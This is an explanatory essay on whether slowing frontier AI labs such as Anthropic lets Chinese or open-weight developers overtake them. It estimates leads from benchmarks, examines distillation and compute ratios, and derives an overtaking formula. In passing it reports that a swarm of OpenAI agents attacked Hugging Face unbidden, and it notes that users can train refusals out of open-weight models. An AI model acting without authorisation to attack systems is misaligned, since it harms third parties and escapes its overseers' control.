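# Does slowing the leading AI developers hand the frontier to less careful ones?

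## The reply and the objection it answers

A small group of mostly American companies trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many researchers, including some who work at these companies, think that capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to make the models safe, and they want the companies to slow down. Politicians and some of the companies often answer that if the careful companies slow down, less careful ones will catch up and take the lead. This argument began as a reply to a particular criticism of the careful companies.

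The *frontier* is the highest AI capability any developer has reached at a given time. A *leader* is a developer at the frontier, and a *follower* is one that reaches the same capability later. The time between the two is the leader's *lead*, or the follower's *lag*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the US companies are usually only a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

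*Safeguards* are measures that stop a model from causing harm, such as trained refusals, filters against misuse, and protection of the model's files from theft. They work best while the developer keeps the model on its own computers. Many followers publish *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download, run and alter. Once people have copies, the developer cannot withdraw the model, and a user with some skill can train the refusals out of it.

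### The ratchet objection

The criticism is that racing to stay ahead raises the capability level that everyone else later inherits. Anthropic is the natural target, since it presents itself as the careful company and also trains models at the frontier. In steps:

1. A careful developer trains a model at or beyond the frontier, to keep its customers and its influence.
2. Its rivals speed up in response, so the frontier moves sooner than it otherwise would.
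3. Followers reach the new level some months later, partly by learning from the leader.
4. Some of those followers have weaker safeguards or publish open weights, so a capability that only a few careful developers held is now available to nearly anyone.
5. The careful developer has lost its edge, and trains a stronger model to get it back.

The level goes up with each turn and never comes down, like a ratchet.

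The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic races towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) so that it can set a good example from the front, and that its racing induces others to race too. Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic in September 2026 over a similar worry. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were both racing towards self-improving superintelligence and that "neither company is acting responsibly", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

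The best-known route of inheritance is *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment* reports that Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling American models through thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic says that smuggled chips and rented American computing power in foreign data centres also help them stay close, according to the same article. The FBI and two other US agencies made a similar accusation of distillation in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless and said that many AI companies distil, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026).

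ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses a wider term, *drafting*, borrowed from cycling, where a rider behind the leader meets less wind. Drafting covers everything a follower gains from coming second, including distillation, methods the leader has already proven, and training data that has become cheaper. The *lag without drafting* is how far behind a follower would be if it gained nothing from the leader's work. The more a follower drafts, the more the leader's racing helps everyone else, which weakens the leader's defence of racing. But a follower that drafts heavily also has less to learn from when the leader slows, so it is less certain that the leader would lose its lead.

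### The premises of the reply

The reply to the ratchet objection is that if careful leaders slow down, less careful developers catch up and become the frontier. Written out, it has five premises:

1. A careful leader slows down.
2. Its followers keep going at their old pace.
3. The gap closes and a follower takes over the frontier.
4. The new leader has weaker safeguards than the old one.
5. The old leader would have used its position better, for instance by *spending its lead*: giving up some of its time advantage over rivals in order to do safety work.

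People who make the reply rarely say how many of the five they are relying on, which matters because the reply has a stronger and a weaker version.

The weak form of the objection is that restraint achieves nothing, because somebody else will build the same thing anyway. It depends only on the premises about speed. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic took roughly this view of a pause by a single laboratory. According to Fudan University's account of the report, a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind technically and commercially without achieving its safety aims, so a useful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop together, with effective verification.

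Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek who writes low-level code for AI chips, reasons the same way in a blog post quoted in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026). He expects AI to match him at this work within six months or a year. He keeps going because he thinks that even if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of DeepSeek's model, other companies' models would still advance and end his career.

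The weak form is overstated if taken literally. Suppose a leader would reach some dangerous capability in January and its nearest follower would reach it in October. If the leader stops and the follower carries on as before, the capability arrives nine months later than it otherwise would have. Restraint achieves nothing only if the follower is right behind or nobody can do anything useful with the extra time.

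In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thinks that extra time would have been close to useless when people first proposed a pause in 2023. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous models. He thinks extra time would be more useful now because researchers can learn a great deal from current models. In his view, an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment (getting models to behave as people intend).

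The strong form claims that restraint makes things worse, which depends on the premises about safeguards and about the old leader's conduct. Amodei makes this claim about China in the same essay, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes at length. He predicts that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run alignment risks that US companies are preventing, and that even if nothing went wrong, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Better safeguards in Chinese laboratories would ease the fear of an accident but not the fear of domination.

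Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks the rest of the argument is more asserted than shown. He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. Drones also need minerals, engineers and assembly lines, which a better model does not supply. It seems fair to ask anyone who makes the strong form of the argument to name a capability and say what it would let the new leader do that it could not do before.

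The claim that the old leader would behave better also depends on who is judging. Neither Liu nor Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, would agree that the frontier is safe with today's leaders. Liu does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI cheaply and openly, and he especially does not want Anthropic to control it. In September 2026, Chen cited the capabilities of both companies' technology and warned of serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, The Korea Times reported.

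### Who slows, who overtakes and what slows

When one laboratory slows alone, the developer best placed to pass it is probably another American company that is level with it or a few months behind. The weak form is most plausible in this case. The strong form also needs an argument that the American laboratories differ a good deal in how careful they are.

If all the US laboratories slow together, the next in line is probably Chinese, which is the case most American politicians have in mind. If everyone slows, nobody is left to overtake, so the reply fails unless somebody cheats. Susan Rice, national security adviser under President Obama, has pushed for a negotiated freeze with China on training and releasing new models until both governments can make sure that people stay in control of them. Amodei would require any such agreement to have "ironclad verifiability", or limits modest enough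 that cheating would not be a military catastrophe. Both positions appear in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

The argument also depends on who overtakes the leaders. An open-weight developer may be neither Chinese nor American. The Institute of Foundation Models, which the United Arab Emirates backs, develops open-source AI tools, and one of its researchers estimates that its model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. If an open-weight developer took the lead, the worry about safeguards would be most serious, because anyone could remove them. The worry about domination would be weaker, because everyone else would have the model too. Many Chinese laboratories publish open weights, so someone who says "China" may have either or both worries in mind.

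In another version of the objection, China gains without reaching the frontier. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that one way to win the AI race is to own the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks China is already ahead there, and cites three billion downloads in six months for Qwen, a Chinese model. Amodei wants inspectors inside laboratories, tests before release and an owner who can withdraw a model. An open-weight model has no such owner, so on Leavy's reading the plan would keep American companies from competing to supply that model. That may be right, but it concerns market share and influence, and does not show that a less careful developer would reach dangerous capabilities first.

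Finally, a company can slow its training of new models, its internal use of them, or their public release. Internal use has become important because of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. A company could postpone a model's release for months while using it to build its successor. ChinaTalk therefore separates limits on inputs, such as computing power or automated research, from rules that make companies hold back finished models for testing. A release delay does not slow the company's internal progress, and it leaves followers with fewer new models to learn from. The reply is therefore much weaker against a release delay than against a stop to training.

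Some proposals would barely slow developers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* looks at the most discussed AI safety bills, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which would, among other things, require the largest companies to disclose the internal document that sets out what their models may and may not do. Publishing a document takes very little time, so anyone who uses the reply against such a law needs to explain how it would delay a company by months.

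### From Anthropic's founding to the dispute of 2026

A form of the reply goes back to Anthropic's founding. Researchers alarmed at OpenAI's pace after it released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 left to start the company, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they reasoned that when many actors can build powerful AI, a great deal depends on how they build it. A company that built carefully could publish its safety methods, attract the best staff and push its competitors to match it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI, but he concedes that being ahead also accelerates the field.

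The reply about China became influential in Washington over the same years. The Biden administration restricted Chinese access to advanced chips. According to Transformer, it did so partly out of a belief that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) would gain irreversible dominance.

Amodei had his own reason for supporting those restrictions. In a February 2025 interview for ChinaTalk, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, Schneider (2025) asked him how he squared them with his warnings about racing. Amodei answered that if the United States and China were neck and neck at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing and there would be basically nothing to prevent it. On this view, a lead makes slowing down possible. Anthropic took a firmer line in a 2026 paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing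 that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up.

In the summer of 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. A week later, in *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argued that the United States could usefully begin by itself. They disputed the premise that followers would keep their old pace, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to distil and worse algorithms to steal.

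The Trump administration was unconvinced. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, in remarks quoted by Axios, adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, reported that the warning came ahead of talks between the two countries. Bessent's estimate of the American lead had changed in the preceding months. In April he put it at three to six months, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. By June he said that China trailed "substantially", in a clip that opens an episode of Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?*. A three-month lead leaves very little room to slow down, but a substantial one leaves some, in which case China's refusal to pause does not by itself show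 that the United States cannot.

Four days after Bessent's remarks Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two things had changed his mind about speed, he wrote. AI had begun to accelerate its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

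1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check safety practices, report incidents and examine how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
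3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous, and he wanted to keep the restrictions on chip sales. Bessent ruled out a pause because he feared such a lead, but Amodei concluded that the danger only limited how long a slowdown could last. As Bauschard summarises Amodei's view, companies in democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects.

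President Trump called efforts to slow AI development a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China eclipse the United States. In Beijing, a Foreign Ministry spokesman spoke of fearmongering, and the state-run newspaper Global Times described the essay as a Cold War playbook, The Korea Times reported.

In November Amodei kept to his position. He called a stop or a pause infeasible and undesirable, in part because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but still argued for going slowly enough to be safe. He outlined legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and Anthropic delayed training its next model. These views are compatible as long as the delay from slowing down is shorter than the lead. An indefinite halt would eventually erase any lead if followers kept moving.

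### The complaint that a freeze protects the leaders

Smaller companies object for almost the opposite reason, that a slowdown would keep the leaders ahead. David Bellamy, the researcher who puts the Institute of Foundation Models six months behind, told NPR that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model today dominate the market. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, said a blanket slowdown coordinated privately by the companies would lock in the lead of the few laboratories with the most computing power, capital and distribution. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that shut-out rivals would have to sell themselves to an incumbent or close. Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and that this will hold back improvements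 to paid subscriptions.

Chinese commentators make the same complaint on a larger scale. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told Global Times in *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) that the front-runners want to turn a short-term lead into lasting institutional barriers. Liu Dian of Fudan University said that established companies can absorb the cost of audits and safety tests while later entrants struggle to, which would favor the leaders even without a freeze. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily, another state newspaper, comparing the American proposal to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

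All of these critics stand to gain from a fast race, and the leaders from a slow one. Global Times emphasizes that Amodei's September essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public. Such motives are a reason to check the arguments carefully, but we cannot tell from them whether a particular slowdown would close the gap or preserve it.

That depends mostly on whom the slowdown binds. If only the leaders slow, followers gain on them, which is the danger Bessent describes. Bellamy and Frosst fear a slowdown that binds everybody and so keeps followers where they are. The same slowdown cannot both let a follower such as Cohere catch up and prevent it from doing so. An agreement that covered only the three or four largest laboratories would, if anything, help a company like Cohere.

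Both complaints can be true of the same rule, though, if they concern different followers. An American law that required expensive tests from every domestic developer might hold back a small company in San Francisco and leave DeepSeek free to advance. Bessent has made both complaints together. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, he told a House committee that the large laboratories must not capture the regulators, called for more open-source AI, and said it matters "whether the good guys or the bad guys have this". His position is coherent if he means American start-ups in the first case and Chinese laboratories in the second. It fits less well with the version of the reply in which open-weight developers are the careless ones, since an open-weight model is available to the bad guys too.

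A worldwide slowdown is the hardest case. It best answers the reply, because no one is left to overtake the developers who slow down, but it also does the most to preserve the current ranking. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any pacing agreement that would leave it permanently second. Describing the Chinese view to The Korea Times, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to computing power.

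## How long a leader can slow before it is overtaken

If a leader slows while its followers keep going, how long it can stay ahead depends on how large its lead was at the start. Researchers estimate leads by giving many models the same tests (*benchmarks*) and comparing the models' scores and release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on this index, and GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores about 158.

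### Open-weight and Chinese models

According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, from January to late May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and counted the time since the most recent date on which the best model anywhere was not significantly better.

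The researchers used a lenient test of whether an open-weight model had caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, they re-estimated them many times from resampled results and counted the model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the re-estimates. When they required a strictly higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows how the stricter count works. Moonshot released it on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The first American model to score higher, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, came out on 18 November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore five months behind on its first day, and its lag grew by a day every day after that.

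Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged the frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. The longest gap followed GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. No Chinese model surpassed it until May 2024. Every model at the frontier in those years was American.

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between the two averages does not mean that open-weight developers are three months ahead of Chinese ones. The Chinese average covers earlier years (its data end in December 2025) and uses a stricter test, which counts two models as level only if their scores are within one point. With the stricter test applied to open-weight models too, the averages are six and seven months.

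The lag could differ for the abilities that worry people most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The four-to-seven-month estimate comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws in software. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on them as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

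The higher figure comes from tests in which a model attacks simulated computer networks on its own. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks and cannot tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

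Both comparisons are with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and nobody yet knew how soon open-weight models would match them. In an October 2026 measurement listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The two organisations use different tests, so it is hard to say whether the gap in hacking had widened again or had never narrowed much.

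Followers tend to appear closer to the leader on benchmarks they choose themselves. DeepSeek reported that its April 2026 model, V4 Pro, was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested V4 Pro on benchmarks it had chosen in advance, some of them private, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 74% on a public software-engineering benchmark, compared with 81% for GPT-5.5, but on one that CAISI had built and kept private, the scores were 44% and 78%.

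CAISI borrowed its method from exam design. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers choose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and then check when American models reached the same ability. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds on any given task were about 12 times as good.

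*How far behind are open models* compared public with private benchmarks more generally and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies, which may run open-weight models badly. Poor hosting probably does not explain CAISI's result, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores.

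Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, raised the same doubts in July 2026. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that its benchmark results, taken at face value, seemed to show it level with the American frontier. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models.

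These results suggest that four months is too low. Seven months seems a reasonable working estimate for both the best Chinese models and the best open-weight models.

### American rivals

The leading American companies are much closer to one another. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus displaced it in February 2024. By June 2026 first place had changed hands 17 times, according to Epoch AI. No later leader lasted 100 days, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

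These figures are for individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its o1 then led for another 98, so the company was continuously in front for more than six months. Some changes of leader reflect score differences smaller than the measurement error. Nobody has published a good estimate of the usual lead of one American company over the next. Two months is a plausible assumption, and it fits Amodei's remark that the companies are usually only a few months apart.

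### Models that companies keep to themselves

All these estimates use release dates, but a company may have a model for months before the public does. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that partner organisations had already been using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before its public release, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). In June, the index still ranked GPT-5.5 Pro first and listed an early version of Mythos Preview without a score.

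Tang Jie, chief scientist of Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), said in January 2026 that the gap between China and the United States may be widening because American companies have many unreleased models (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026).

Release dates understate a lead only if the leader holds finished models longer than the follower does. For example, if American companies hold a finished model for three months and Chinese companies for one, the true lead is two months longer than the release dates suggest. ChinaTalk adds two months for this reason, which would bring the American lead to about nine months. This is one analyst's guess, and outsiders have little to check it against. Between two American companies, the delays probably mostly cancel out.

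The lead that matters depends on the danger. Release dates are the right measure of the risk that criminals will use an open-weight model, because criminals cannot download a model before its developer publishes it. The models that companies use internally matter more if the concern is who will automate AI research first.

### The overtaking formula

Let G be the lead in months and s the leader's speed as a share of its normal speed, so that s is 0 for a full stop and 0.5 for half speed. Measure capability in months of normal progress. The leader starts G months ahead. After T months it has gained sT, while a follower that keeps its normal pace has gained T. They are level when

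G + sT = T

which gives

T = G / (1 − s)

A follower seven months behind catches up in seven months if the leader stops and in 14 if the leader goes at half speed. If the leader does not slow, the follower never catches up.

| Follower | Lead (months) | Full stop | Half speed | Three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American rival (assumed) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Open-weight models, lenient test | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
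| Chinese models, average | 7 | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| Chinese models, allowing for unreleased ones | 9 | 9 | 18 | 36 |

Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer but does not increase the total delay. When the follower catches up, the leader is exactly G months behind its own original schedule, whatever speed it chose, because (1 − s)T = G. A leader that is seven months ahead can stop completely for seven months or spread the same delay over two years.

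A leader that slows down alone therefore cannot delay any capability by more than G months. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels. That is longer than any of the average leads, so the American companies could not provide it unless their followers slowed down too.

A single delay shortens the lead by the length of the delay. WSOC-TV reported that Anthropic's November delay to training its next model will last at least six weeks, which Amodei called "substantial". Six weeks would cut a seven-month lead to about 5.5 months and a two-month lead to about half a month. The lead may shrink by less, because Anthropic can keep improving its existing models in the meantime.

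The formula uses an average lead, but the actual lead varies. A company that planned on seven months could find that the nearest Chinese model was only four months behind. The formula is also based on followers keeping a constant pace. They may slow down if the leader gives them less to build on, which would make T longer.

It seems safer to assume that Chinese developers, at their normal pace, would not overtake the American leaders if nobody slowed. eWeek reported that researchers from Alibaba, Tencent and several start-ups, speaking at a conference in Beijing in January 2026, put the chance of a Chinese company doing so within three to five years below 20%. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to 100 times as much computing power. Yao Shunyu of Tencent was more hopeful, and pointed to how quickly Chinese companies took the lead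 in electric cars.

### A laboratory that slows alone

Suppose an American laboratory is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and drops to half speed while everyone else carries on. After four months the American rival has caught up, and the Chinese developer is still five months behind both.

The rival, another American company, then moves into first place. Because it never slowed, it stays five months ahead of the Chinese developer, and the United States' lead shrinks by two months. The slowing laboratory falls behind the Chinese developer too after 14 months, when the rival has already been in first place for ten.

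If one laboratory slows alone, the first developer to overtake it will almost certainly be American. The claim that China will take the frontier if Anthropic slows therefore depends on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the others slowing as well.

If all the American laboratories went at half speed, the Chinese developer would take the frontier after 14 months.

To stay ahead for a year, a company has to run at no less than 1 − G/12 of its normal speed, which is 83% against the American rival two months behind but only 42% against the Chinese developer. A company that wants to stay ahead can therefore slow only a little by itself, but much more if its American competitors slow too.

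### Safety rules that cost days

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that the best-known American safety bills would slow developers very little. The most expensive requirement is probably testing whether a model could help cause mass casualties. He guesses that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that do similar testing, spend $5 million and $15 million a year respectively, and he allows $25 million for a large company. Training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add about a thousandth to that cost.

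People at AI laboratories told him that the burden would mostly be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested that it would total 1% of training costs. He adds perhaps another 1% for measures safety advocates might ask for next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

Alexander compares this with America's roughly tenfold advantage over China in computing power, which he thinks gives it a lead of one to two years. After a 2% increase in costs, American companies could still train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best. If every tenfold advantage gives the same lead, the increase would shorten America's by three to six days. Alexander warns that selling China advanced chips could cut the advantage to about two to one, which by the same arithmetic would shorten the lead by eight to 17 months.

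The ten-to-one figure is rough but does not look exaggerated. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The measured lag is shorter than one to two years, partly because followers benefit from the leaders' work, but a delay of a few days is trivial even against a seven-month lead.

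Alexander considers the objection that his estimate is ten times too low because there will be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10% would double the cost of training and halve the computing advantage. On the same assumptions, this would be a real slowdown of roughly four to seven months, and he accepts that a delay of this length might tip a close race.

His comparison works for rules that mainly cost money. But a rule that costs little can still take a long time to satisfy if a company has to wait for permission before it trains a model. In November Amodei called for blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. While such a block on training was in force, s would be close to zero for the most capable models, so the China argument does apply to a rule like that.

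### When AI speeds up AI research

Every month of progress counts equally in the formula. Recursive self-improvement could change that, because a more capable model would also speed up its developer's progress.

There are early signs of this. METR, one of the nonprofits in Alexander's estimate, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that much of the speedup came from using AI, WSOC-TV reported. At that pace, a six-week delay gives up about as much progress as a three-month delay would have the year before.

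Even at a steady pace of progress, a lead of a few months makes a noticeable difference. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every four months, according to scaling01. At that rate, a model two months ahead can do tasks about 1.4 times as long, and one seven months ahead more than three times as long.

The effect of automated research on the leader's room to slow depends on which developer automates first. Suppose automation doubles a developer's speed and only the leader has it. The leader could then run at half its new speed without the follower gaining on it, for as long as the follower lacks the same tools.

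Suppose the leader stops just short of automating its research and the follower automates. In the simple formula, a leader that has lost first place can return to normal speed and stay level with the new leader. Here the follower is moving twice as fast, so the old leader falls behind by another month of normal progress every month until it automates too. A lead of a few months just before automation could therefore matter much more than the same lead a year earlier.

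Alexander sees the same problem in China's strategy. By his account, China accepts models one or two years behind and tries to win by putting them into robots, drones and factories sooner. He thinks this is sensible if AI remains an ordinary technology. But if American models became superintelligent while Chinese ones were still approaching that point, the drones would no longer be much of an advantage.

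So far, public measurements do not show leaders pulling away. If Anthropic had doubled its speed and its followers had not, their lag should be growing quickly. Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and at four months in early 2026. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed. The most likely explanation is that followers have sped up too, although these figures would miss a growing lead in unreleased models.

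## Whether followers slow down when leaders do

The overtaking formula assumes that a follower makes a month of normal progress every month, whatever the leader does. Amodei makes the same assumption when he sets a limit on how long US companies can slow down, describing the Chinese projects that would overtake them as "unpaced" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). Chinese companies have kept pace since 2023, but they have always had better American models to learn from. They might move more slowly without new ones.

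scaling01 separates two gaps that are easy to confuse. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the frontier was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach today's frontier. The seven-month average for Chinese models is a backward-looking gap, and the formula treats it as a forward-looking one. The two are equal only if the follower covers the same ground as fast as the leader did. It might go faster because the leader has shown what works, or slower because it has fewer chips.

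In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask what the gap between American and Chinese models would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into homegrown ones, which come from domestic computing power, talent and data, and ones derived from the United States. The derived capabilities come from smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models as research tools. Some of these benefits would survive a slowdown, since smuggled chips would keep working and returning researchers would still know what they had learned in the United States. But Chinese developers would have fewer new American models and methods to copy.

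### What followers take from the leaders

Distillation is the best-documented channel from leaders to followers. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic had counted over 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Some of the increase may reflect better detection, and all the counts are Anthropic's own.

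Distillation saves followers a lot of computing power because they can skip much of the trial and error that leaders now use to train their models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model tries many solutions to a problem, and training strengthens whatever worked. American companies use more than half of their computing power for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, Hindustan Times reports. A follower can train on the finished solutions instead. It can also target a particular skill by choosing its prompts, as the think tank CNAS (2026) points out.

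Chinese companies appear to copy coding more than any other skill. According to ChinaTalk, MiniMax concentrated on coding and accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million interactions.

Followers also benefit from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI suggests there may be a "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others to try to reproduce it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public.

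Waiting also makes training cheaper. According to ChinaTalk, frontier companies pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments, which sellers offer more widely at much lower prices some months later.

Leaders can also influence what followers work on. According to a source cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI had not launched ChatGPT.

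### Thirteen months of lead from computing power

The most influential estimate of what all this is worth comes from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. ChinaTalk describes its reasoning in three steps:

1. The top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power for AI as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese ones rent abroad.
2. Going by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, this advantage alone should give the United States a lead of about 13 months.
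3. Distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for the Chinese laboratories.

That leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to the measured one. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, distillation helps Chinese companies about as much as quadrupling their chips would.

The fourfold figure fits the 6.5 months if every doubling of computing power is worth the same amount of time. Let R be the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. Then the expected lead in months is

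13 × log₂(R) / 4

A sixteenfold advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling accounts for 3.25 months of the American lead. Quadrupling China's computing power would remove two of those doublings and shorten the lead by 6.5 months.

The third step seems the least secure. ChinaTalk says the institute calibrated it against scarce evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its reasoning model R1. Hindustan Times describes a result of this type, in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

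This is a large gain, but it is hard to convert into months of progress at the frontier. The student was a small model, and the test covered only mathematics. DeepSeek was also distilling its own model, whose full reasoning it could read, whereas American companies now hide their models' reasoning. A Chinese company training a large model on what it can extract from Claude might gain much less.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly concludes that the gap could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the present gap at three to six months, so his estimate implies a gap of a little under six to 12 months.

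Estimates for the first two steps also differ. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage in computing power at nine to one. An October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis, cited by Just Security, gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14%, a ratio of about 5.3 to one. Both figures could be right, because the Federal Reserve compared whole countries and the Institute for Progress compared leading laboratories. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, converts a tenfold advantage into a lead of one to two years, which is more time per doubling than the institute allows.

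The table applies both conversions to each ratio.

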